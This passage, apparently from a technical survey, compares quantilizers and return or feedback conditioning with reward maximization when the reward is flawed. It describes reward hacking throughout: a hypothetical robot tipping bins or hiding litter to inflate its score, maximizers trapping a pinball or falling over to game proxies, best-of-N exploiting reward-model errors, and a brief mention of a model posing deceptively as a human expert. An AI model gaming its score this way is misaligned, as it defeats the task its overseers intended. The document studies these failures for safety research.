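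Corrected labels do not remove errors in the proxy, because a shift spent tipping the bin really does achieve a count of 20. If the company retrains its robot only on the newest runs and requests the top 10% of them each time, bin-tipping rises from 0.2% to 2% in the first round, 20% in the second and 100% in the third. Each round is a quantilizer, but its base distribution is the previous round's behaviour. After n rounds, the limit relative to the original demonstrations is

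$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{n}$$

so three requests for the top 10% are equivalent to one request for the top 0.1%. Exponential weighting compounds as well, since n rounds with a constant of λ equal one round with λ/n. With λ = 10, the robot tips the bin on 0.9% of shifts after one round, 3.6% after two and almost all of them after ten.

The company can slow the growth by keeping the original threshold or by mixing old recordings into each new training set. The table shows the share of requested shifts on which the robot tips the bin.

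| Round | New top 10% each time | Fixed threshold of 8 | New top 10%, half the data original | New top 10%, 95% of the data original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 20% | 2% | 11% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 100% | 2% | 56% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 100% | 2% | 100% | 3.6% |

The fixed threshold stops the growth because every shift passes it after the first round, so later rounds filter nothing out. Making original recordings half of the data delays the takeover by only one round, because selection multiplies bin-tipping by ten and halving that still leaves a fivefold increase. Original recordings have to make up more than 90% of the data to prevent the takeover. At 95%, bin-tipping levels off at 3.8%, but the robot also improves much more slowly.

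*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves a general version of this result. If people or programs repeatedly select a model's outputs according to a reward and retrain the model on the selection, the process maximizes the expected reward. The model never has access to the reward function or the rejected outputs. Repeatedly imitating selected behaviour can therefore maximize a reward even though no single step does. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) notes that mixing in real data keeps the model closer to its starting point, although rewards still rise.

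Developers have a reason to choose the riskier settings, because they can perform better. *Online Decision Transformer* compared a fixed exploration target of 7,200, twice the return requested in evaluation, with targets set at a percentile of the returns achieved so far. The fixed target worked best, and higher percentiles worked better than lower ones.

Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, found that targets far from the expected return, such as very high ones, hamper online finetuning. To address this, they added updates from TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the model towards actions with higher estimated value. This helped most when the original data had low rewards.

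*Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (2026) goes further and uses only reinforcement learning updates. It drops the corrected labels, which make these updates unstable because the model chose its actions under one requested return but is trained as if it had received another. Both methods replace some or all of the imitation with explicit maximization, so the 1/q limit does not apply to them.

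### Whether gradual change is safer

Compounding takes several rounds, which gives people a chance to intervene. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests using the rounds deliberately. A user would ask for the work of a pretty good biologist, rather than the world's best on their best day, and let the model's idea of "pretty good" improve over time. The commenter offers this as another option but does not know whether it would be safer.

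In the robot example, a supervisor who watches 100 random shifts in each round has an 18% chance of seeing at least one tipped bin at the original rate of 0.2%, and an 87% chance after the first round, when the rate is 2%. The supervisor can then give the shifts with tipped bins a score of 0 before bin-tipping becomes normal. A maximizer that discovers the trick may go straight from never using it to always using it, without a stage at which it is common enough to notice but rare enough to correct easily.

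This depends on the supervisor recognizing the problem. If the robot pushes litter under the sofa, the room looks clean and watching more shifts may not help. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, in a reply to the commenter, considers it plausible that a continuous path leads from ordinary human behaviour to a very dangerous model. Each step could look like a small improvement on the last. The paper still considers gradual improvement better than asking for superhuman performance directly.

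### Setting the limit from the reliability of the score

A designer can also choose q according to how reliable the proxy is known to be. With U for the proxy reward and V for the true value, as before, suppose that the proxy never understates the value and overstates it by at most k on average across the demonstrations. A quantilizer multiplies that average error by at most 1/q, so

$$\operatorname{E}[V] \;\ge\; \operatorname{E}[U] - \frac{k}{q}$$

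where both averages are over the quantilizer's behaviour. Carey calls demonstrations adequate when they satisfy a condition of this kind. A teacher may leave something out of the score, but then has to demonstrate it properly.

A smaller q raises both the average proxy reward and the possible error, and the designer picks the q with the best guarantee. If a tipped bin is worth 0, the robot's count overstates the value by 20 points in 2 of 1,000 shifts, so k is 0.04. The table compares this case with one where the designer knows only that k is at most 0.5.

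| Request | Average count | Guaranteed value, k = 0.04 | Guaranteed value, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation) | 5.32 | 5.28 | 4.82 |
| Top 10% | 8.24 | 7.84 | 3.24 |
| Top 0.2% | 20 | 0 | −230 |

The top 10% is the best choice when the score's errors are known accurately, but plain imitation has the better guarantee when they are known only vaguely. The switch happens when k is about 0.32.

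Estimating k is hard because rare errors matter most and are the hardest to measure. A designer who checks 100 random recordings has an 82% chance of seeing no tipped bins, and if so might conclude that k is 0 and that maximization is safe. A cautious designer would use an upper limit on k instead. If no shift can be overrated by more than 20 points, then after 100 checks without an error the designer can be 95% confident that k is below about 0.6, and a k of 0.6 would still favour imitation. Justifying a request for the top 10% would take about 185 checks without an error.

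Each check requires someone to judge how good a shift in behaviour actually was. A round of retraining changes the behaviour the model starts from, so the designer has to check again.

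## Whether conditioning games a flawed reward less: tests and disputes

In theory, asking for the top tenth of the recordings limits the harm a flawed score can do. Few experiments have directly compared conditioning with maximization under the same flawed score. Carey ran one of the earliest and also worked out which kinds of flaw the theoretical limit covers.

### Stated and unstated rewards

Carey splits the true value V of a behaviour into two parts:

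$$V = U + I$$

U is the stated reward the designer gives the system, and I is everything the designer wanted but left out. If the cleaning robot's stated reward is its litter count, I is negative for a shift in which the robot breaks a vase and positive for one in which it warns people about a gas leak.

No strategy can guarantee anything if I can take any value at all, so Carey assumes that the demonstrators show what the designer failed to state. Demonstrations D are k-adequate if

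$$\operatorname{E}_{D}[I] \ge -k$$

A small k means the demonstrators behaved well on average in the respects the score ignores. Carey then looks for the strategy with the best worst case over every I that meets this condition. Which strategy that is depends on how far the values of I can extend in each direction.

Suppose first that I never exceeds some number c, so the score can miss only a limited benefit. Imitating the top fraction q then guarantees

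$$\operatorname{E}[V] \;\ge\; \operatorname{E}[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{(1-q)\,c}{q}$$

where the averages are over the quantilizer's behaviour. With a suitable q, no other strategy has a better guarantee.

If I instead has a lower limit of −c and no upper limit, either plain imitation or outright maximization gives the best guarantee. Imitation guarantees the demonstrators' average U minus k, and maximization guarantees the highest U minus c. According to Carey's theorem, the worst case of any strategy is below both figures. The proof shows only that it can't exceed the larger one, but that is enough to establish that no strategy has a better guarantee than the better of these two.

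If unstated harms and benefits can be arbitrarily large, only imitation is guaranteed to do as well as the demonstrators. Any other strategy takes some action more often than they did and another less often. If the first action had a huge unstated harm and the second a matching benefit, the demonstrators' average would stay the same, but the strategy would do very badly.

The table applies these results to the 1,000 shifts of the cleaning robot, with k = 0.04. Maximization here means imitating the shifts with the highest recorded count.

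| What the litter count can miss | Imitation | Top 10% | Maximization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of any size, no benefit | 5.28 | 7.84 | 0 |
| Harm of up to 10, benefit of any size | 5.28 | −1.76 | 10 |
| Harm and benefit of any size | 5.28 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The top 10% does badly in the middle row because every one of its shifts might do 10 points of unseen harm, while the other 900 shifts do enough unseen good to keep the average at −0.04. Most real scores leave out both harms and benefits, so a designer who cannot put an upper limit on the missing benefits has no theoretical reason to prefer imitating the top 10% to plain imitation.

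### Three tasks with flawed scores

Carey tested the idea by changing the rewards in three standard simulated tasks.

| Task | Human recordings | Stated reward | True reward | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill and did not finish |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
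| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for time the ball is trapped | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

Carey drove the car by hand. Carey and a student volunteer steered the hopper for about four hours using six keys. The pinball games came from a public dataset of people playing Atari. The quantilizers cloned the top 50%, 25%, 10% or 1% of the recordings, ranked by stated reward. The maximizers were reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error. For Mountain Car, Carey picked an algorithm that performs well when given the true reward, so poor learning can't explain its failure.

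All three maximizers earned a high stated reward and a low true one, and the quantilizers beat them on every task. The quantilizers did much less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, cloning the top 1% clearly beat imitation, but cloning larger fractions barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is true for the maximizers, but it outperformed imitation only in Hopper.

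Quantilization had a theoretical guarantee only in Video Pinball, where the part of the true reward left out of the flawed score is never positive. The flawed score still helped in Hopper because it happened to track the true reward among human players. People who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so the recordings with the most lean were good ones to copy.

In Video Pinball, training on smaller top fractions of the 380 recordings did not reliably raise even the stated reward. This suggests that the networks failed to learn from so few games (the top 1% is about four). Return conditioning might have done better, as it did with scarce data in Breakout.

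Carey's maximizers also had no KL penalty or other restraint, so the experiment doesn't show how quantilizers compare with the penalized reinforcement learning that developers use for language models. In Li and colleagues' reversed-reward tests, the Decision Transformer held up better than methods that maximize estimated value, but this was because it largely ignored its labels, not because it followed flawed labels moderately.

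### Human ratings of language models

For language models, the main alternative to conditioning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. With conditioning, a developer instead puts each text's rating in front of it and trains the model to predict the text that follows. The user then starts a prompt with a high rating.

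Supporters of conditioning argue that it exploits raters' mistakes less. A user can ask for a rating that human writers regularly earn, whereas reinforcement learning keeps pushing the model towards whatever raters overrate, such as a confident tone. Conditioning should also preserve variety, because the model learns the whole range of text that earns a given rating. This helps users who want several continuations to choose from.

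These supporters concede that conditioning exploits raters too, and does so more as the requested rating rises. They also accept that conditioning loses some performance, because predicting text of every quality is harder than learning to write well, and models tend to do worse on harder tasks.

Critics reply that conditioning and RLHF both produce a network that assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a user can sample cautiously from either. They add that RLHF does not push real models to the highest possible score, because developers inspect the outputs and notice when a model scores well only by exploiting flaws in the reward model.

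Critics also point to text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022 that learned by imitating highly rated samples, without reinforcement learning. It seemed to lose variety just as RLHF models do. When asked for a random number, for example, it strongly favoured 97. Observers at first blamed RLHF for this.

This is weak evidence against conditioning, since the model imitated only good samples and did not learn what distinguishes them from bad ones. Heavy training on a small set of samples may make a model's output less varied under any objective. In theory, neither method should produce more varied output than the other, because penalized reinforcement learning and conditioning on a suitably random target have the same ideal result.

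### A model of truth and persuasion

A small mathematical model gives conditioning a clear advantage. Suppose a language model combines three skills. Skill A makes text both true and persuasive, skill B makes it true, and skill C makes it persuasive. Their contributions a, b and c vary from one output to the next, independently and with normal distributions. The language model gives them weights α, β and γ, which add up to 1, so truth T and persuasiveness P are

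$$T = \alpha a + \beta b, \qquad P = \alpha a + \gamma c$$

Raters reward persuasiveness, but the designer wants truth. Among outputs with persuasiveness p, the average truth is

$$\operatorname{E}[T \mid P = p] = \alpha\mu_A + \beta\mu_B + \frac{p - \alpha\mu_A - \gamma\mu_C}{1 + \left(\dfrac{\gamma\sigma_C}{\alpha\sigma_A}\right)^{2}}$$

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of each skill's contribution. More persuasive outputs are truer on average because skill A adds to both.

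Suppose the three weights are equal, the averages are 3, 3 and 6, and the standard deviations of A and C are both 3. An ordinary output then averages 3 for persuasiveness and 2 for truth, and requesting a persuasiveness of 6 raises the average truth to 3.5. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty instead puts all the weight on skill C, which has the highest average among the skills that persuade. Its outputs also average 6 for persuasiveness, but their truth is 0.

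The advantage depends on which skill persuades best. If the averages of A and C are swapped, reinforcement learning gives all the weight to A and reaches a truth of 6, and conditioning reaches only 4.5. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever most effectively causes high scores, while conditioning keeps the existing mix of skills and selects whatever tends to accompany high scores.

Critics object that the gap arises because the imagined model can adjust only three weights. A more flexible model trained with a KL penalty would learn the exponentially weighted distribution. With a penalty of λ = 2/3, that distribution averages 6 for persuasiveness and 3.5 for truth, the same as conditioning. The example also treats the two methods unequally, because a return-conditioned network limited to the same three weights couldn't produce the conditioned distribution either. Getting the 3.5 would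 require generating many outputs and filtering them.

The example also doesn't explain why filtering real language models' outputs by a flawed score can eventually make them worse, as experiments with best-of-N sampling show. In the example, stronger filtering always increases truth.

### One overrated sentence in a million

In another example, conditioning has an advantage that does not depend on the model's capacity. Suppose a language model can write a million ordinary sentences, all equally likely, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. It can also write one adversarial sentence, equally likely, that the reward model mistakenly scores at 100,000. About 10,000 ordinary sentences and the adversarial one score above 99, so if the model is asked for a score above 99, it writes the adversarial sentence about once in 10,000 outputs.

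Penalized reinforcement learning has no good setting for this case.

| Method | Chance of the adversarial sentence | Average score of the other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a score above 99 | 0.01% | 99.5 |
| KL penalty, λ = 10,000 | 2.1% | 50.1 |
| KL penalty, λ = 5,000 | 99.8% | 50.2 |
| KL penalty, λ = 10 | almost 100% | 90.0 |

A penalty strong enough to suppress the adversarial sentence leaves the ordinary ones almost unchanged. More generally, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high scores despite a KL penalty, with no more true value than the original model.

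But a designer can get the same protection in reinforcement learning by capping the score at 100. With the cap and λ = 1, the ordinary sentences average 99 and the adversarial one again appears about once in 10,000 outputs. Like a request for the top 1%, the cap works because the size of the error no longer matters.

### Whether safe requests are strong enough

A request that is safe because it stays close to human behaviour may also be too weak to be useful. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises this objection about a system that acts like a random good person. Such a system is very unlikely to take over the world, but it is also very unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry, because both outcomes are rare in human behaviour.

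Suppose one human attempt in a million solves such a problem. Asking for the top 1% of attempts raises the chance of success to at most one in 10,000. Reliable success requires asking for the top millionth, which could also make a disaster up to a million times more likely, raising its chance from one in a billion to one in 1,000. Return conditioning would also need a successful attempt in its training data to imitate. Extreme requests might also make the model stop imitating humans and instead simulate, for instance, a deceptive AI posing as a human expert.

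The model of truth and persuasion has the same problem. If skill C averaged 15 instead of 6, reinforcement learning would reach a persuasiveness of 15, while only about one ordinary output in ten billion would be that persuasive. Conditioning would keep more truth but could not match reinforcement learning's score.

The reply that quantilizers only need to be safer than systems with no basis in human behaviour holds only if the human behaviour is safe and the task does not require strict filtering. On this view, the safety of the training data matters more than the balance between safety and filtering. Developers could also train a second model on the filtered outputs to avoid generating many outputs for each request.

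A commenter adds that the guarantee fails if the hidden harm from an action has no upper limit. Under Carey's theorem, the guarantee holds as long as the demonstrators' average hidden harm is limited. The objection still matters in practice, because if a single action can do unlimited harm, no number of harmless samples can establish that the average is low.

### Evidence from best-of-N sampling

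The largest body of relevant evidence on language models concerns best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers. It leaves the model unchanged and can make an answer at most N times as likely as before. Conditioning on a return in the top 1/N is limited in the same way. Best-of-N sampling can still exploit a flawed reward, so such a limit is not enough to prevent exploitation.

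*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which optimizing a reward model too hard, through either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, lowered quality as judged by a stronger reward model. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) tested several language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and used a general-purpose reward model to choose among N answers. As N grew, accuracy rose and then fell, although the scores of the chosen answers kept rising.

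Huang and colleagues also prove that part of the problem is unavoidable. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the score on ordinary answers. For any method of using the score, there are cases in which it falls short of some better policy by at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C = \operatorname{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

where π* is the better policy and π_ref the original model. If the better policy makes its answers 100 times as likely as the original model does, C is 100 and the shortfall is 2.5 times the score's typical error. Replacing maximization with conditioning can't remove a loss that comes from missing information about value.

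How stronger selection affects true quality depends on where the reward's errors are. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state a theorem that it changes direction at most once for any true reward, but this is too strong. Suppose an answer is good only if its score is either in the top 10% but not the top 0.1%, or in the top hundred-millionth. A single random answer is then good about 10% of the time, the best of 100 about 90% of the time, the best of 100,000 about 0.1% of the time, and the best of ten billion almost always. The theorem's conclusion does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises.

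Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models to imitate the preferences of a larger one, in some cases with 25% of the labels wrong. For each of 800 prompts, they selected among 12,600 answers. Where hacking occurred, they avoided it by choosing the right N for best-of-N selection, or by picking answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked. In a separate test with artificial errors in only the top 5% of scores, this random selection earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50. Finding the right setting required some true scores. Where a reward model always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting was no selection.

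Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) come closer to directly comparing selection and penalized maximization in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained smaller ones on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then applied best-of-N and exponential weighting to the same 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts. For both methods, the best true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation for best-of-N and 99.1% for exponential weighting.

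These figures show that the two methods benefit from extra labels in much the same way. They do not test reinforcement learning itself, because exponential weighting only approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning by reweighting existing answers. An actual reinforcement learning run might find high-scoring answers that the original model would almost never write.

The theory in the same paper applies to any method that learns from the comparisons, including conditioning. It assumes that the true values of answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. In the simplest case, where every answer suits every prompt, the average gain over the original model is at most

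$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2m)\}}$$

where K is the KL divergence from the original model and m the number of comparisons. With 600 comparisons, the labels limit the gain to about 3.8σ, and with 300,000 to about 5.2σ. So 500 times as many labels raise the limit by only 37%, and moving further from the original model cannot make up for labels that nobody supplied.

Even asking for a modest score can fail if a common output scores higher than it should. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an exact example with five possible answers.

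| Answer | Original probability | True value | First flawed score | Second flawed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The first score is too high for two rare, poor answers, and the second is too high for the most common answer, which is worthless. Wahi calculates the results of best-of-N and exponential weighting with each score. The next table uses the same numbers and adds requests for a top fraction.

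| Method | True value, first score | True value, second score |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Top 20% | 0.79 | 0 |
| Top 0.5% | 0.10 | 0 |
| Best of 4,096 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Exponential weighting, strongest setting tested | 0.40 | 0.09 |

With the first score, a request for the top 20% does very well because the overrated answers are too rare to dominate the results. With the second, the same request returns only the worthless answer. That answer was already so common that doubling its frequency is enough to exclude every other answer, even though the limit allows a fivefold increase. Wahi concludes that no method is safer for every flawed score.

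Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, provide the strongest theoretical support for percentile requests. They measure success by win rate, the chance that the chosen answer has a higher true reward than an ordinary one. By this measure, best-of-N is close to optimal if N is well chosen, but a larger N still leads to hacking. To prevent this, they generate N answers and return a random one from the top N/M. With M = 10 and N = 1,000, for example, the program picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring answers. This approximates a quantilizer with q = 1/M, which they prove is the exact solution to a version of the problem that penalizes making answers more than M times as likely.

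Apart from a constant factor, the shortfall in win rate is then at most

$$\mathcal{E}_M + M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \frac{1}{N}$$

Here ε_pw is roughly the share of pairs of ordinary answers that the reward model puts in the wrong order. The first term measures how much of the better policy cannot be matched if no answer may become more than M times as likely. Generating more answers can only reduce the bound, whereas the corresponding bound for best-of-N contains a term that grows with N. The designer still has to choose M, and the guarantee needs an accurate reward model. If the model misorders 10% of pairs, the middle term reaches 1 when the top 10% is requested, so the bound is uninformative.

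Win rate also counts every loss equally. An answer slightly worse than usual and one that causes a disaster each count as one loss, so a method can have an excellent win rate and still do serious harm when it loses.

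## Labels from human judgements, learned scores and written feedback

A robot simulator can calculate a reward at every step, but no formula measures whether an answer is helpful or a remark is cruel. When a task depends on such judgements, developers get labels from people, from programs that predict people's judgements, or from written comments. They don't have to write a reward function by hand, but their models learn to produce whatever is labelled as good, even when the label is wrong.

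### Tags for good and bad text

Language models are first trained to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. This is behaviour cloning applied to writing, so a model learns to reproduce insults and sloppy code along with everything else. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this with conditional training in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. Software scores each sentence or line of code and puts a "good" tag in front of it if the score reaches a threshold, or a "bad" tag if it doesn't. The model then learns to predict the tagged text. Its user starts each piece of writing with the "good" tag, much as a user of the Decision Transformer requests a high return.

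The experiments covered three tasks, each with a different judge. The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens.

| Task | Judge | What the judge measures |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid offensive text | Detoxify, a classifier that learned from rated online comments | Estimated probability that a sentence is toxic |
| Avoid personal information | Scrubadub, a detector that uses text patterns and name recognition | Detected items per character |
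| Write tidy Python code | pycodestyle, a style checker | Violations of Python's style guide per character |

On the first task, the average toxicity score of the model's text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011.

The method's main attraction is that a model can learn from bad text without imitating it. A forum post might correctly explain how to repair a pump but insult the person who asked. A developer who deletes all offensive documents loses the explanation too. With tags, the model can learn about the pump and associate the insult with the "bad" tag. In the tests, filtering reduced general ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks, as measured by how far the model's predictions were from those of a much larger model. Conditional training did slightly better than ordinary pretraining on a reading test but worse at writing working programs, where filtering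 matched or beat conditional training.

Starting the tags earlier also helped. The score for personal information (lower is better) was 0.0013 when the tags covered all of pretraining, 0.0018 when they covered only the second half, and 0.0023 when they covered only the last tenth. Korbak and colleagues conclude that it is better to learn good behaviour from the start than to learn bad behaviour and then try to unlearn it.

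All three scoring programs measure proxies for the qualities people want. Scrubadub counts the names of people, places and organizations, so it can penalize a news report about a mayor as well as a leaked home address. The style checker gives full marks to a tidy program that computes the wrong answer. Asking the model for "good" text therefore means asking for text that these programs would pass. Korbak and colleagues also used the same programs to score the finished models, so the results would not reveal the programs' mistakes.

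After ten rounds of searching for prompts that provoke bad behaviour, conditional training still beat ordinary pretraining by up to a factor of ten on toxicity and personal information. But the search was still finding prompts that provoked worse behaviour, with no sign of levelling off.

### Scores for a model's own text

A year earlier, Lu, Welleck and colleagues, in *Quark*, had the judge score text the model wrote. Their method repeats three steps. First, the model continues a set of prompts and a program scores the results. Second, the program sorts all the text collected so far into five equal groups by score and gives each group its own label. Third, the model trains to produce each continuation given its label, with a KL penalty. In the next round, the model writes with the top label in front of each prompt.

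The labels are relative, so the top label stands for higher scores as the collection improves. Selection therefore compounds over the rounds, although text from earlier rounds and the KL penalty slow it down. Lu and colleagues describe the method as a way of optimizing a reward function.

The experiments measured toxicity with Perspective, a Google service that rates comments. They compared Quark with the original GPT-2, a version of GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic text, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Human raters also saw pairs of texts and picked the less toxic one, or neither.

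| Model | Chance of at least one toxic text in 25, according to Perspective | Raters found Quark less toxic | Raters found this model less toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 21% | 7% |
| GPT-2 with further training | 36.0% | 12% | 12% |
| PPO | 4.4% | 12% | 12% |
| Quark | 3.5% | | |

By Perspective's scores, the further-trained GPT-2 was ten times as likely as Quark to produce something toxic, but the raters saw no difference. These results don't strictly conflict, because Perspective's figure depends on the worst of 25 texts, while the raters compared single texts. On story prompts, which Quark had not trained on, the raters favoured Quark over both models. But Perspective was used both to provide the reward and to evaluate the results, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it reflects some social biases.

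Later work replaced these narrow judges with language models that assess quality in general. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate documents for qualities such as expertise and factual accuracy, and to write a critique of one or two sentences. They then placed either a label from "low" to "high" or the critique before each training document. A 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with labels on part of its data averaged 48.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for ordinary training. In a related run, the gain disappeared when the model was not asked for high quality, as one would expect if it had learned to imitate good and bad documents separately.

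The judge did less well on code. In a run that used critiques, the score on one programming benchmark rose from 35.7 to 45.9, but on another it fell from 49.6 to 47.5. Cui and colleagues attribute the fall to their grading instructions, which they wrote for general text and which don't cover a program's correctness or efficiency. This is plausible, although the same instructions helped on the first benchmark.

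### Comparisons in place of a reward

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to score either one. The usual way to use such comparisons is to fit a reward function to them with the Bradley–Terry model, in which

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

where R is the total reward of each attempt. A lead of 2 points, for example, means that people should prefer A 88% of the time. Once fitted, the reward function can label every recording. Cui and colleagues did something similar for small datasets in which nearly all documents got the same rating. Their judge compared pairs of documents, and the program turned the results into scores and then into the usual five labels. This raised the average benchmark score from 45.4 to 46.1.

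Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reward*, dispense with the separate reward function. In their method, OPPO, one network compresses each recording into a list of numbers z, and another learns to reproduce the recorded actions from the situation and z. So far this uses no information about quality. The comparisons then teach the system a further list z*, which represents ideal behaviour. For each pair, training reduces

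$$\max\{\, d(z^*, z^+) - d(z^*, z^-) + m,\; 0 \,\}$$

where z⁺ and z⁻ summarize the preferred and the rejected recording, d is the distance between two summaries, and m is a fixed margin. Suppose the margin is 1, the preferred recording is at a distance of 3 from z* and the rejected one at 2.5. The loss is then 1.5, and training adjusts both z* and the summaries until the preferred recording is closer by at least 1. To use the model, the developer conditions it on z*.

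The comparisons therefore provide both a ranking of the recordings, by closeness to z*, and a target, which normally come from a reward. Nobody has to choose a return to request. Closeness to z* can also score any run that the first network can summarize, recorded or not, so it is in effect a learned reward function for whole runs. It differs from an ordinary one in that the model acts on the full summary, which can hold more information than a single score.

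On nine datasets of simulated walking and running robots, OPPO averaged 79.7. A Decision Transformer averaged 79.4 with the true rewards and 75.9 with a reward function fitted to comparisons. When Kang and colleagues replaced OPPO's target, z*, with the summary of the best recording, OPPO's average fell to 64.7, and with the summary of the worst it fell to 49.9.

A script made the comparisons in those tests, presumably by checking which recording had the higher true return, so the labels still depended on a hand-written reward function. In another test, people familiar with robots made the comparisons. On four datasets of walking and hopping robots, OPPO averaged 95.6, while IQL averaged 84.4 with the true rewards and 83.7 with rewards fitted to human comparisons.

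Reducing the number of comparisons from 50,000 to 500 lowered the hopping robot's average score over three datasets from 94.4 to 83.6. Most of the loss came from the recordings made while a policy was learning, where the score fell from 88.9 to 68.5. Those recordings are the most varied, and Li and colleagues also found that correct rewards mattered most for them.

A comparison shows which attempt is better but not whether either is acceptable. If two recorded shifts both leave litter under the sofa and a judge prefers the faster one, that preference still pulls z* towards it. OPPO also lacks a protection that return conditioning offers, the option to request a moderate return that demonstrators often reached. The ideal z* need not match any recording, so we can't use how often demonstrators reached it to limit how far the model moves from the recordings. A cautious user could instead condition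 on the summary of a run known to be acceptable, but would probably lose performance.

### Requests for a written comment

A score discards most of what a judge thinks. "Correct but repetitive" and "concise but full of typos" might both become 0.8. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, arranges methods by how much of a comment they keep, from conditioning on the full text to reducing it to a single number. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a feedback-conditional policy, which conditions on the full text of comments as the Decision Transformer conditions on returns.

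For mathematics, the procedure is as follows.

1. A language model with 7 billion parameters writes eight answers to each problem. The researchers discard problems on which all eight answers are right or all are wrong, then pick one right and one wrong answer to each of the others.
2. A second language model, GPT-5-nano, compares each answer with the reference solution. It writes a casual comment like a user's, a more careful one like a reviewer's, and a score from 0 to 10.
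3. The first model trains to produce each answer, right or wrong, given the problem and the comment on that answer.
4. The online stage begins. The program draws a positive comment at random, places it before a problem, and has the model write four answers.
5. GPT-5-nano comments on the new answers. The model trains on each answer with the comment it actually received, which may differ from the one requested, and the program returns to step 4.

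A user of the finished model puts a positive comment before the question. The table compares the results with those of two methods that use scores. Rejection sampling trains the model only on correct answers. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, has the model write several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

| Method | Five mathematics tests | Three general reasoning tests |
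|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Rejection sampling | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Comments, before the online stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Rejection sampling, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Comments, with the online stage | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The comments worked about as well as the scores, and most of the gain in mathematics came from the online stage. The 38.7% result is from the best of several settings. The default setting, which made one update per batch of answers instead of four, reached 35.3%, or 32.8% when the comments were casual, like those a user would write.

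The model learned from bad answers without imitating them. On one mathematics test, the original model scored 63.8%. Before the online stage, the trained model scored 68.5% when Luo and colleagues asked for an answer that would receive a positive comment, and 17.1% when they asked for one that would receive the comment "Incoherent and incomplete". Asking for answers that would receive a comment about superfluous code increased the share containing code from 22.7% to 74.3%. The model could therefore still produce bad answers for anyone able to write such a request.

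In the online stage, many of the positive comments praised answers for being concise, so the model wrote shorter ones. These earned more praise for concision, training reinforced them, and the answers kept shrinking while training became unstable. Luo and colleagues solved the problem by removing comments about length from the requests, after which the answers grew steadily longer. They had thereby decided that brevity should not count towards an answer's value, even though the judge had praised it.

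### The reward inside a request for praise

Luo and colleagues write that their method works "without relying on verifiers, scalar conversion, or data filtering", but they used all three to prepare the data for their experiment. They used correctness checks to discard problems, and scores from 0 to 10 to decide which comments counted as positive. The judge also saw the reference solution, which is not available for most open-ended questions. These aids may not be essential, since a person could write the positive comments by hand and the training objective contains no scores.

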